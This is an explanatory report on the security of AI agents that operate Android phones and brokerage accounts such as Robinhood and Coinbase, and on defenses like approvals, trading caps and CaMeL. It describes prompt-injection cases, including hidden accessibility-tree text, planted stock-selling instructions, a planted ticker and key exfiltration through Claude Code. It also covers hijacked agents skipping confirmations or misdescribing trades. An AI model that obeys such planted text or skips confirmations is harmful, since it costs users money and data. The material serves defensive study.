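# Security risks of AI agents that operate phones and trading accounts

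## How AI agents operate phones and trading accounts, and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. Software gives the model a description of its surroundings, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result so the model can choose the next one. Unlike a chatbot's text, which is written for a person to read, an agent's output can become a tap on a button in a delivery app, a message to a colleague or an order for shares. In 2026 agents reached ordinary consumers in two settings where mistakes cost money. Google began to let its Gemini assistant operate other companies' apps on some Android phones, and Robinhood, an American online broker, opened its trading system to AI agents.

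Giving AI agents access to phones and trading accounts creates security problems that older software did not have, or had in milder form. An attacker can feed an agent false information or hide instructions in text it will read, which the agent may then follow. An agent can also make mistakes without being attacked. Companies and researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would rely on user permissions and supervision, others would rely on limits that ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides, and others would keep third-party agents out of apps and accounts altogether. Much of the disagreement depends on how agents get their access and what information they receive while using it.

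### The loop at work

*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent as working in a loop. The agent reads the screen, reasons about what to do next, and issues a command, such as to tap, scroll, type text or open an app. It then reads the changed screen and repeats the process.

When Google announced the Gemini feature that operates apps, *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) gave the example of ordering pizza for a family with particular tastes. The user holds down the power button and tells Gemini what everyone wants. The software opens the delivery app and sends the model the request and the first screen. The model returns one action, such as a tap on the search box. The software performs it, then sends the model the request again with the new screen and some record of the steps so far. In this way the model types the name of a restaurant, reads the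 results, opens one, reads the menu, adds a pizza, checks the basket, finds a topping missing and goes back. An errand that takes a person two minutes may well need dozens of these passes. Google designed Gemini to alert the user before a purchase, and the user can watch or take over at any point.

At each step, the model reads new text from the screen, almost none of it written by the user. In a food delivery app, for example, restaurants write the menus, customers write the reviews, and marketing staff write the banners. Notifications from other apps may also appear on the screen.

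A stock order takes fewer steps and needs no screen. Pieced together from Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a support page for customers, it runs roughly like this:

1. On a desktop computer, the customer adds the address of Robinhood's server to an AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, logs in, and opens a dedicated account, which is a separately funded account and the only one in which the agent may trade.
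2. The customer gives an instruction. One of Robinhood's examples has the agent buy $100 of a stock whenever the price drops by 2% or more within a day.
3. The agent asks for the current price and for the cash available. It does so by calling tools, which are functions that an outside service offers to the agent.
4. The answers come back as text, and the model compares the fall in price with the threshold.
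5. If the condition holds, the model writes a call to the order tool with the stock, the direction and the amount. Depending on what the customer asked for, it either shows the order first or sends it straight off.
6. Robinhood executes the order and notifies the customer. The agent reads the confirmation and returns to step 3 at the next check.

Since late September, Robinhood customers have no longer needed an outside AI product. According to 金融界's *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, customers name an agent in the Robinhood app, open the dedicated account, and choose one of two OpenAI models or one from Anthropic, all without programming.

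The rule about the 2% fall depends on numbers from the broker. Many of the instructions Robinhood suggests are looser. One has the agent search news and industry reports for little-known companies and build a portfolio of them, and another has it weigh news and social sentiment for and against a stock. With instructions like these, steps 3 and 4 bring in text written by strangers, and the customer wants that text to influence the trade.

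### Four ways to act

The most general way for an agent to use an app is through the screen, as a person does. In this method, called screen automation, the software takes a screenshot, a model that can interpret images locates the buttons, and the software simulates taps or types into fields. It needs no help from the app's developer, and McCullough presents it as a way to cover the many tasks for which no dedicated connection exists yet. The agent sees whatever the screen shows and can do whatever a finger could, but accuracy suffers. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* describes browser agents that hunt for the right button by trial and error. Its reporter recalls taking back control because the agent was spending too long on something simple.

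Anyone whose words or pictures appear on the screen can plant text for an agent that works from screenshots. This could be an advertiser, a seller who writes a product description, a stranger who leaves a review, or the sender of a message. The text has to appear in the screenshot, so a user who is watching may notice it unless it is very small or faint.

That modest protection disappears when an agent reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of each screen that Android keeps for screen readers for blind users and other assistive software. The tree lists the elements on the screen with their text, a description of their contents, their position, and whether they respond to taps. Deivasigamani and colleagues explain that phone-agent frameworks favor the tree because it uses fewer resources and is more reliable than screenshots alone. The two open frameworks they studied, MobileRun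 and Mobile-Use, rely mainly on the tree and supplement it with screenshots. An agent that reads the tree can operate the same apps as one that reads screenshots, and it gets the exact text of the labels.

But the tree can contain text that never appears on the display. For one test, the researchers built an app that showed the user harmless content and put a further instruction only in the tree. They list many places where an outsider could leave text for an agent, including a notification, the terms and conditions of a web page, the description of a calendar event, a shopping list, the notes field of a contact called "Mom", and a window that one app draws over another. They also list the guidance documents that MobileRun lets users store on how to operate particular apps. The agent loads these documents when it makes its plan, so anyone who can alter one can get text to the agent before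 it looks at the screen.

App functions let an agent use an app without operating its screen. A developer declares named actions, describing what each does and what information it needs, and the agent calls them directly. Google's framework for this on Android is AppFunctions. McCullough gives the example of the photo gallery on Samsung phones. When the user asks Gemini for pictures of their cat, Gemini finds the matching function, the phone runs it locally, and the photos appear in the Gemini app. Apple's counterpart is App Intents, which iPhone developers use to declare actions for Siri and the Shortcuts app. The agent can do only what the developer chose to offer, which is much less than it could do by controlling the screen. It sees what the function returns, without advertisements or unrelated notifications.

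An agent that calls functions still reads some text written by outsiders. A function that returns the day's appointments will normally return their descriptions too, which other people can write by sending an invitation. The agent also chooses among functions by reading what developers wrote about them, so a dishonest developer can use that text to manipulate the agent.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent discover and call the tools an outside internet service offers. McCullough compares it to AppFunctions, which does roughly the same for apps on a phone. Once the user logs in to the service and grants access, the agent acts with the user's authority, within limits the service sets. At Robinhood, a connected agent can trade only in a dedicated account, but it can read all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions, order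 history and watchlists. Robinhood's launch announcement (2026) told customers that the agent would have access only to the funds they deposit in the dedicated account. That is true of spending, but because the agent can read the other accounts, a hijacked agent could in principle give away a complete financial history without placing a trade. Robinhood's credit card for agents is more restrictive, by default giving the agent one virtual card and no other account information.

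An attacker would have a hard time altering the prices and balances that a broker's server returns, but a trading agent seldom reads only that data. It also searches the web for news and may be connected to the user's email or files, so an emailed instruction could lead it to call the order tool. The number of outside sources is also growing. In September, Robinhood opened a marketplace in its app through which agents can use research from 11 outside providers, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). These are established firms such as Nasdaq, and nothing suggests that any of them is a danger, but each adds another source of text for a program that can trade.

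### The confused deputy

Phones and brokers already have defenses against rogue software. Android runs each app in a sandbox, which prevents it from reading other apps' data, and asks the user before an app can access contacts or location. A broker verifies a login before accepting an order. These controls check whether a program is allowed to take a particular action, and the user has already given the agent permission. A hijacked agent can therefore use its legitimate access for purposes the user never intended, without escaping the sandbox or stealing a password.

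Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 for an incident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into software a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the operators' billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, which destroyed the records. Every permission check passed because the compiler was doing the writing, and the system had no way to tell on whose behalf it wrote.

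An AI agent is a deputy with much wider powers, and it takes its orders in plain English. Deivasigamani and colleagues define an attacker who controls only content that the agent comes across during its ordinary work, and who does not touch the user's request, the model, or the agent's code, standing instructions or tools. By the usual standards of phone security, nothing on the device has gone wrong in such an attack. Sandboxing stops one app from reaching into another, but an agent can carry information between them by reading the first and acting in the second. In one test case, a window from the Chrome browser tries to redirect an agent at work in Telegram, a messaging app.

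The broker also cannot tell from an order whether the customer or a web page prompted it, because a hijacked agent's orders arrive over the same authenticated connection and in the same format as any others. Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise or monitor the agents that customers bring from outside. Narrow permissions limit the damage, since an agent that can trade in only one account can lose only what that account exposes, but they do not make the agent less likely to mistake a web page's text for the customer's instructions.

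### Prompt injection

Attackers confuse agents chiefly through prompt injection, in which they write text that causes a language model to depart from the instructions it is supposed to follow. The programmer Simon Willison named the technique in 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model, for example by sending a company's chatbot a message meant to make it drop its rules or reveal its hidden instructions. The company bears most of the consequences. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read while working for somebody else, who is the victim.

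*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. The paper sorts attacks by how the planted text reaches the model. An attacker can leave the text on a public page for a search to find, send it directly, for instance in an email that an assistant will process, or trick users into copying it from a website and pasting it into the chat. A short piece of planted text can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The researchers tried such attacks on real products, including the version of Microsoft's Bing chat that ran on GPT-4. When a user opened the chat beside a web page, instructions on the page that were invisible to the user could steer the model. The researchers also observed that an attacker might not need to script the details, since a model that receives only a goal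 may work out the steps.

Greshake and colleagues ran their experiments more than three years ago, and better models have since replaced the ones they attacked, but their explanation of the weakness is less dated. They argued that once an application retrieves outside text, the line between data and instructions blurs, and processing untrusted text becomes comparable to running a stranger's program.

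The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection by having the application send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web page and the tool's reply all become one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. Developers insert markers to show which part came from whom, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence. Models learn a tendency to follow them, which may be strong, but no separate mechanism enforces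 it.

Perfect labels would not remove the difficulty either, because useful work often requires an agent to follow instructions in what it reads. A user may ask it to buy what is on a shopping list, follow a recipe, or do what a colleague requests in an email. An agent that ignored every instruction in every document would be safe from this attack but not very useful. Deivasigamani and colleagues propose that an agent should treat the text of apps as untrusted data unless the user explicitly authorizes it as a source of instructions. This principle seems right, but someone or something must still judge what the user has authorized. In one of their tests, the agent has to summarize a grocery list that includes the phone's build number, which identifies its software version. To fetch the number, the agent has to leave the notes app and open the settings. A person would find the item odd and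 skip it, even though it is written in the same form as the groceries on the list.

### Hijack, deception and error

Prompt injection is only one way an agent can end up doing something its user did not want. Suppose a customer who holds shares in a company tells an agent to follow the news and reduce the holding if the outlook worsens, and the agent sells all the shares.

The agent may have opened a web page where somebody had hidden a message telling AI agents to sell this stock. In this case, called hijack by instruction, the company's outlook has not changed, but the agent is acting for whoever wrote the message instead of for the customer.

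The agent may instead have read a fabricated report that the company had lost its largest client. The report contains no commands. The agent followed the customer's rule but relied on a false fact, and a careful human might have done the same. This attack is an information injection, and the failure is deception by false facts.

An agent can also go wrong when no attacker is involved. It might mistake a quarterly figure for an annual one, or read "cut by 20%" as "cut to 20%" and then get the arithmetic wrong. Robinhood warns customers that agents can make errors, misinterpret instructions and act on incomplete or outdated information. On phones, Android Authority's reporter worries about agents choosing the wrong contact, setting reminders nobody asked for and making unintended purchases.

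An unwanted sale looks the same to the customer whether the agent was hijacked by commands in a web page, relied on a false report or misread a percentage, but the remedies differ. A filter that recognizes commands in web pages may stop the hijack, but it won't catch a false report that contains no commands. Asking the customer to approve the sale helps against a misread percentage, but less against a convincing fake, since the customer may have read and believed the same story. Provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and who could have altered it, can help against both kinds of attack but not against a misread percentage. A cap on order size limits the loss whatever the cause, but it doesn't stop wrong orders that fall below the cap.

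Real cases can be hard to classify as planted commands or planted lies. A message that falsely says a payment has failed and needs sending again is both. After a loss, a record of only the orders the agent placed may not show why it placed them. The distinction still matters when interpreting experiments, because a low success rate for planted commands does not show how the same agent handles planted lies.

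### How many people use them

In February 2026 Google released screen automation as a beta on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones. It worked only with selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and South Korea, though McCullough announced plans to expand it with Android 17. AppFunctions was already more widely available, working with calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers.

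Robinhood opened to AI agents on May 27, 2026. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents, The Information reported. In its second-quarter results of July 29, Robinhood (2026) put the number at nearly 100,000, with over $100 million in them. At its September 29 product event, Robinhood (2026) gave a figure of more than 150,000 customers. The accounts held more than $250 million by the company's earnings call in late October, according to the transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

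The 150,000 agent accounts are equal to about 0.5% of the number of funded customers that Robinhood (2026) counted at the end of October, which was 28.9 million, and they hold less than $1,700 on average. A Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers use the agents mainly for research. The agents still make nearly 30 million tool queries a day, or about 200 per account, according to company figures reported by TradingPedia, and most of these queries are very unlikely to be orders. The agents' reach has grown faster than the sums they handle. At launch they could trade only shares, but Robinhood added options and cryptocurrency within about two months. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the version inside the app is available to millions of customers without their having to connect anything.

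## The case for access under user permissions and supervision

Companies that open their products to agents argue that customers want to hand over tedious work, and that some will do it whether or not a company helps them. Somebody who wants an agent to trade for her overnight can give it her password, or install an unofficial program that logs in as her. When Robinhood launched its service in May, it promised direct access "without the workarounds or unofficial APIs" that customers put up with elsewhere (an API is an interface through which one program uses another). Building an official route gives a company controls that it lacks over agents that log in unofficially. It can ask for the user's consent, restrict what the agent reaches, make it stop before important steps, and show the user what it is doing.

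The safety argument is clearest at a broker. A program that holds the customer's password can do anything the customer can do after logging in, including withdraw money, and the customer may have to change the password to shut it out. An agent that connects officially gets a fixed set of tools. In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a support page, listed ten. Seven looked up information, one simulated an order and returned warnings, and two placed and canceled orders. None moved money out of the account. Agents can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, but according to Finder, a site that compares financial products, they still cannot transfer, stake or lend the cryptocurrency. An attacker who hijacks such an agent can cause a bad trade but cannot send himself the money. He would need an indirect way to profit, such as owning a thinly traded stock that the agent buys.

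This argument is strongest for people who would otherwise have used a workaround. In May, Robinhood described its intended customers as tech-savvy, but it offers its newer in-app agents to anyone, including people who know little about AI. Few of the people offered these newer agents would have shared a password with a program or installed an unofficial one. For the rest, the official route creates a new risk, so the companies also have to show that their controls keep it small.

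How much people want to delegate is also uncertain. Finder reported that by mid-November Robinhood had counted about 200,000 customers with agent accounts and more than $1.6 billion in notional trading volume. That is several times the roughly $250 million the accounts held in late October, although notional value can overstate the money at stake in options trades. A Robinhood executive told The Information that customers were largely experimenting, some by comparing an agent's results with their own and others by setting several agents against each other. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) cites research in which 63% of consumers would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49% would let it fill out and submit an application. Those figures support a design in which the agent searches freely but asks before committing the user to anything, which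 is roughly what Google has tried to build.

### Gemini on Android

Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains how users control Gemini when it carries out tasks in other apps, such as ordering groceries to be sent to the user's mother. Gemini starts such a task only when the user asks. The first time, the Google app requests the screen automation permission, which lets Gemini read and operate the screens of other apps. The user picks "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow", and can change the setting later.

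"Ask every time" limits consent to one task, while "Always allow" also covers tasks the user has not thought of yet. None of the three settings lets Gemini read an app without also letting it tap. If the user refuses the permission, Gemini can still reach some services through direct connections, which Google calls Connected Apps and which have their own settings. Gemini uses a direct connection instead of operating the screen when the connection can do the job.

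Google also limits screen automation to selected apps and to adults with personal accounts, which excludes accounts from an employer or school. In *Android's Agentic Future*, a statement of its security principles, Google says that Gemini can enter only the apps the user allows, and it promises switches for individual apps later in 2026. The help page describes one general setting and a design that keeps Gemini to the apps and actions relevant to the task. A switch for each app would be a firmer control because the user sets it in advance, whereas the system has to judge relevance during the task, and planted text can distort that judgment.

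If Gemini offers a plan, the user confirms it first. Gemini then works in what Google calls a virtual phone environment on the device, where it opens the grocery app and fills the basket in the background, even if the user closes the chat. The user can open a live view, stop the task or take over. Gemini's screen is separate from the user's, but it uses the real app and account, and Google warns that items may stay in the cart if the user abandons an order halfway.

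Gemini may hand the task back to the user at the most sensitive steps, which are entering passwords and payment details, signing in, creating an account and finalizing a transaction. Google calls this "take control". It tells users to enter passwords and payment details directly in the app and never in the chat. This is a good rule, because an agent that never receives a password cannot repeat it. The rule gives less protection after the user has signed in, because Gemini can then act in the account without the password. For less sensitive steps, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, Gemini asks for confirmation and then continues by itself.

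Google words these promises cautiously, saying that Gemini "may" pause and "aims to" ask. Its own list of possible mistakes includes completing a purchase without the user's permission, and its examples of prompt injection include an order placed without confirmation and a changed delivery address. The pauses are therefore a weaker protection than a block that only the user can lift. Google does not explain on the help page what triggers them. If the model that has just read a malicious product description also decides whether the next tap counts as a purchase, the description could mislead it about both what to do and whether that is a purchase. Separate software that recognized the payment screen would be harder to fool. Google says it is building further protection against prompt injection into Android, similar to Chrome's protection for automated browsing.

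The remaining controls show the user what the assistant is doing. While Gemini operates an app, a notification that the user cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen. Google has also announced that Android's Privacy Dashboard, the settings page that shows how apps have used sensitive permissions, will list which AI assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. This log would help a user notice that an assistant had opened a banking app while ordering groceries, but not that it had ordered the wrong groceries, because the log does not record purchases.

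### Who may call app functions

An agent needs a different permission, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS, to call other apps' functions directly, and the user's consent is not enough to grant it. The Geek, a Russian technology site, reports that Google currently reserves the permission for its own software and that a small group of Gemini testers has access. Other developers can apply to an early program, but Google does not guarantee them a place. The permission does not appear in Android's settings or its developer menu. Google reportedly wants rules and restrictions in place before it gives agents in general this access.

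Caution is reasonable, since an agent with this permission could call functions in every app that offers them. But it means a phone owner who prefers another company's assistant cannot grant it the same access as Gemini, however much she trusts it. Google says it wants Android to be an open platform on which other developers and phone makers build agents. For now, Google decides which agents may use the safer route, so the makers of other agents have reason to fall back on reading the screen.

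Apple leaves more of the decision to each app's developer. Through App Intents, a developer can require the device to be unlocked for an action and can write code that asks the user to confirm before it continues. Because the app itself requests confirmation, the request doesn't depend on the assistant recognizing that a step is risky. But every developer has to think of adding these safeguards. With screen automation, Google tries to protect users even in apps whose developers did nothing to prepare for agents, but it has to recognize dangerous steps from outside the app.

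### Robinhood's dedicated account and Trade Approvals

Robinhood's main protection is the dedicated account. A customer who puts $500 in it normally limits the agent's losses to $500 without having to monitor the agent. Trading on margin, meaning partly with borrowed money, would weaken that limit. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, allowed for agent accounts with margin and warned that losses could then exceed the original investment. The terms for customers may differ.

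The agent can still read the customer's other accounts. When a customer connects an outside agent, the terms of the AI company they chose govern that data. According to the employee agreement, the in-app agent sent much the same data to the model's provider, under a contract with Robinhood that barred the provider from training models on it. Employees tested the agent with a model from Anthropic. Robinhood therefore has more say over the data when customers use the in-app agent, though the data still leaves its systems.

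Robinhood has changed its approach to approval considerably since May. At launch, customers could require manual approval for every purchase on the credit card for agents. For trades, Robinhood promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". The June list of tools had separate calls for simulating an order and placing it. A well-behaved agent would simulate the order, show the customer the result and wait for an answer. But Robinhood warned that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it to act without approval. Whether the agent waited for approval therefore depended on what the customer had said in a conversation and on whether the agent followed those instructions, which a hijacked agent may not do.

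Trade Approvals turns that instruction into an account setting. According to the employee agreement, when the setting is on, the agent presents each trade for the customer to review and confirm before submitting it. When it is off, the agent may trade with no further review. Robinhood was still building the setting during the tests and told employees not to rely on it. By the time it announced the in-app agents on September 29, it had decided to turn approvals on by default and let customers change this at any time. At the end of October, Robinhood still promised the same default on its product page for the agents, *Put institutional power to work*.

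The default applies to the in-app agents. Robinhood has less control over outside agents connected over MCP, but Finder reported in mid-November, citing Robinhood's documentation, that Trade Approvals were still rolling out for them and that some customers did not have the feature. Those customers can ask their agent to show each order first, as they could in May.

For customers who do have the setting, its protection depends on where the check takes place. If Robinhood's servers hold each order until the customer confirms it in the app, no agent can skip the step. If the agent itself asks for confirmation in its chat window, a hijacked agent can skip the request or describe the trade falsely. The definition in the employee agreement, under which the agent presents the trade, would fit either arrangement.

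Whatever the approval setting, Robinhood sends a notification for every trade and keeps a live feed of the agent's activity. The customer sees these after the trade has happened. The customer can then disconnect the agent with one tap, but under the employee agreement, pausing or disabling the in-app agent only prevents new instructions and does not cancel an order that Robinhood has already received. Robinhood also says that its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. That is plausible for the in-app agent, because Robinhood logged its conversations during the tests. It is less obvious how Robinhood would see a conversation with an outside agent, which is on another company's systems.

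### Other brokers and exchanges

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened to agents in June and added controls on November 11. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* describes three of them. Users can cap the size of a single trade, cap the total an agent may trade in 24 hours, and choose a percentage loss at which the agent must stop. After a stop, the agent cannot trade until the user turns trading back on in the Coinbase app. Coinbase also plans to let users exclude categories such as derivatives. The limits run on Coinbase's servers, and only the logged-in user can change them, so an agent cannot raise its own limits.

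Trading caps are a form of user permission because the user sets them, but they require much less attention than approving each trade. If a user caps each trade at $100 and the daily total at $500, the agent could make five bad $100 trades in a day, but the exchange would refuse a sixth even if the user were asleep.

Roberts reports that users can also limit how much Robinhood's in-app agents trade at a time. Robinhood refers to limits that the customer sets, but its product page highlights the dedicated account and approvals and does not mention a cap on each trade. The table compares the controls as the two companies and these reports describe them.

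| Product | Who confirms an order | Limits on the money | How the user stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | The customer, if Trade Approvals has reached the account; otherwise only if the agent follows an instruction to ask | Funds in the dedicated account | Disconnects the agent |
| Robinhood, in-app agent | The customer, by default; the customer can turn this off | Funds in the dedicated account; a user-set limit on trades, according to Roberts | Pauses or disables the agent |
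| Robinhood, credit card for agents | The customer, if the customer opts in | A spending limit that only the customer controls | Deletes the virtual card |
| Coinbase for Agents | The November controls add caps but no approval of each order | A cap on each trade and on 24-hour volume | Sets a loss threshold that halts trading automatically |

Webull, an American online broker, also lets customers use outside agents. According to Finder, these agents can trade more types of asset than they can on Robinhood, including futures. Futures let a customer take a position much larger than the deposit behind it, so a mistake can cost more than the same mistake with shares.

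Reports differ on whether Public, another American broker, lets customers connect their own agents. Roberts named it in September, along with Coinbase and eToro, among the firms that allow this over MCP. Finder wrote in November that Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps. Public may do both.

SoFi, an online bank and broker, offers a tool called Composer that avoids much of the approval problem. The customer reviews and approves a strategy once, and ordinary software then executes it, leaving no decisions to an autonomous agent. Software that applies a rule such as "buy when the price falls 2%" does not take news articles as input, so nobody can redirect it with a planted article, but it also cannot respond to a real one. Such a tool gives customers who want a fixed rule most of what an agent would. An agent is worth its extra risk mainly when the task requires judgment about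 text, and that work also exposes it to attackers.

### Supervising an agent that works alone

Google acknowledges that its safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks". It calls monitoring the most important protection and advises against using screen automation for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Both companies leave the user responsible for what the agent does. Coinbase likewise says agents may make mistakes or fail, and that its users assume the risk.

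The case for access still stands despite these warnings. Brokers give similar ones about options, and adults buy options anyway. But the companies are asking users to supervise a product whose main attraction is that it works without them. Gemini fills the basket in the background while the user does something else. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which lets customers give the agent a standing order to research and trade around the clock, and the company suggests running one overnight to look for opportunities. Robinhood also plans to open weekend trading in shares early next year, if regulators agree. Longer trading hours would give customers more reason to delegate and would increase the time agents trade unsupervised.

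If a customer runs a Loop overnight with approvals on, the prices of the proposed trades may no longer be available by morning. Turning approvals off lets the trades go through, but without the customer's review. Under the employee agreement, automated tasks could run as often as every minute and place several trades each time. With approvals off, the tasks could continue until the customer paused or deleted them. Robinhood also had the testers acknowledge that they might not see the quotes and disclosures that normally appear when a person places a trade.

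Supporters of user permissions can reply that supervision should depend on the stakes. A customer might keep approvals on for a large account but turn them off for one holding $200, having decided that she can accept losing that much. A phone user might let Gemini fill a shopping basket unwatched as long as she places the order herself. The reply seems sound to me for small sums, provided the limits hold and people read what they approve.

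Supervision may become harder on phones. In July, Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reported on unreleased code that would let trusted apps see and operate the screens of other apps while the phone is locked. The user would first pair the trusted app with the device by entering a PIN, and would choose which apps it could operate. The agent could then carry out tasks while the phone is in the user's pocket, where a permanent notification would do little to help the user supervise it. Android Authority cautions that features found in unreleased code may never reach the public.

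## The case for enforcing limits outside the model

User permissions determine what an agent can reach, and approval prompts protect only users who read them. Many security researchers therefore also want ordinary software to check each action an agent attempts against rules the model cannot change. Coinbase's trading caps are a simple example.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, argues for making this the general rule. The researchers want developers to treat the model as an operating system treats a program. The operating system allows or refuses each request the program makes to open a file or use the network, without trying to establish that the program is well behaved. Similarly, a model could propose any order or tap, and separate software called a reference monitor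 would allow or refuse it before anything happened.

People who favor enforcing limits outside the model distrust models because they have seen attackers adapt. Training a model to resist planted instructions, or adding a second model to detect them, makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the other 1%. The position paper goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model to tell instructions from data.

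A cap on order size enforced outside the model limits the loss whatever made the agent go wrong, and it still applies after the AI company replaces the model. People can read the rule and test the software that enforces it. If they lower the cap from $500 to $300, they know they have not accidentally permitted something it used to forbid, which nobody can know after retraining a model. AI companies accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses, warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized.

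### Three mechanisms from computer security

The position paper proposes three mechanisms. One is to separate instructions from data, as processors do when they mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both. According to the paper, building a language model that does this is an open problem. Even with perfect separation, an attacker could still supply a false price or account number that the agent used as data.

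Another mechanism is least privilege for each task, which gives an agent only the access its current task needs. Android permissions suit apps with a fixed purpose, because the developer knows in advance what the app will do, but an agent may order groceries in the morning and answer messages in the afternoon. With this limit, it would lose access to the messages while shopping and to the grocery account while answering messages. Robinhood's connection for outside agents did not restrict access this finely, at least in its first weeks. According to *Robinhood let AI agents trade real money*, a post by PolicyLayer, which sells controls for agents, customers had no read-only option, so connecting an agent for research also let it trade.

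Information flow control, the remaining mechanism, governs what happens to data after the agent has obtained it. Software labels each piece of data with its origin and sensitivity, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before the data leaves the system. A trading agent could use a customer's full order history to answer a question but could not put any of it into a web request. Access rules alone cannot enforce this restriction because they only determine whether the agent may read the history.

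One of the eleven real attacks the researchers analyze shows how a partial control fails. Text hidden in a code file got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them to an attacker inside a routine network lookup. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had left the lookup command off the list. A rule against sending out anything derived from the key file would have covered every command, whether or not the developers had listed it.

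### How CaMeL works

The best-known attempt to build such controls into an agent is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues, a team including researchers from Google DeepMind, published in 2025. It builds on an idea Willison proposed in 2023, of dividing the work between a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the resulting procedure, which goes roughly like this:

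1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It sees no web pages, emails or files. From the request alone, it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an email address.
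4. The interpreter tags every value with its provenance and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, the values going into it and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Steps 1 to 3 prevent an attacker from adding new actions to the plan. Planted text may manipulate the quarantined model's answer, but that model cannot call a tool, and the privileged model never receives the answer. The attacker can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

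Steps 4 and 5 protect the values inside the plan. Willison's original design lacked these steps, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding the flaw. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can alter the notes can replace Bob's address with their own. The agent still follows the user's plan, but the document goes to the attacker. CaMeL can be set to block sending to an address that came from an untrusted file, or to ask the user first.

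### A planted ticker in a rebalancing note

Suppose a customer holds $7,000 in a stock fund and $3,000 in a bond fund. She has told her agent which two funds she uses, and asks it to "rebalance to 80% stocks and 20% bonds after reading this note". The note is a market commentary from a website, and somebody has added an instruction for AI agents to put the stock portion into a tiny company whose shares he owns.

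An ordinary agent reads the request and the note as one sequence of text, and may buy the tiny company's stock. Under CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the request. It writes a program that fetches the holdings from the broker, fetches the note, and has the quarantined model summarize the note. The program then calculates that the stock fund is $1,000 short of 80%, sells $1,000 of the bond fund, buys $1,000 of the stock fund, and shows the customer the summary. The planted ticker can get into the summary, but the program never passes the summary to the order tool.

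The privileged model might write a worse program, one that asks the quarantined model which stock investment the note favors and then buys it. Provenance catches this mistake if the policy says that an order may use only values from trusted sources:

| Value | Where it came from | May it go into an order? |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% and 20% targets | The customer's request | Yes |
| The symbols of the two funds | The customer's saved choice | Yes |
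| Holdings and prices | The broker | Yes |
| The summary, and any ticker in it | The note, through the quarantined model | No |

CaMeL applies the policy as each call is made, so it can stop a trading program partway through. If the program sells the bonds first and the policy then blocks the purchase, the customer is left with $1,000 in cash and a half-finished rebalancing. Nikolaou and colleagues address this problem by checking the whole program before it runs. Their software maps the program's possible paths and looks for any that break a rule. One of their sample rules forbids a money transfer whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted text, and a rule for stock orders could take the same form. When a program fails the check, the software describes the offending path to the privileged model, which tries to write a better program.

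The customer still has to be careful with the summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a critique from a security firm, points out that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final message to the user. The summary could repeat the planted recommendation, and the customer could follow it herself.

### When the article is supposed to choose the stock

Suppose the customer asks the agent to "buy what this article recommends". The privileged model can write a correct program, but the ticker has to come from the article. A policy that bars untrusted tickers from orders would block the task, while allowing them would let whoever wrote or altered the article choose what the agent buys.

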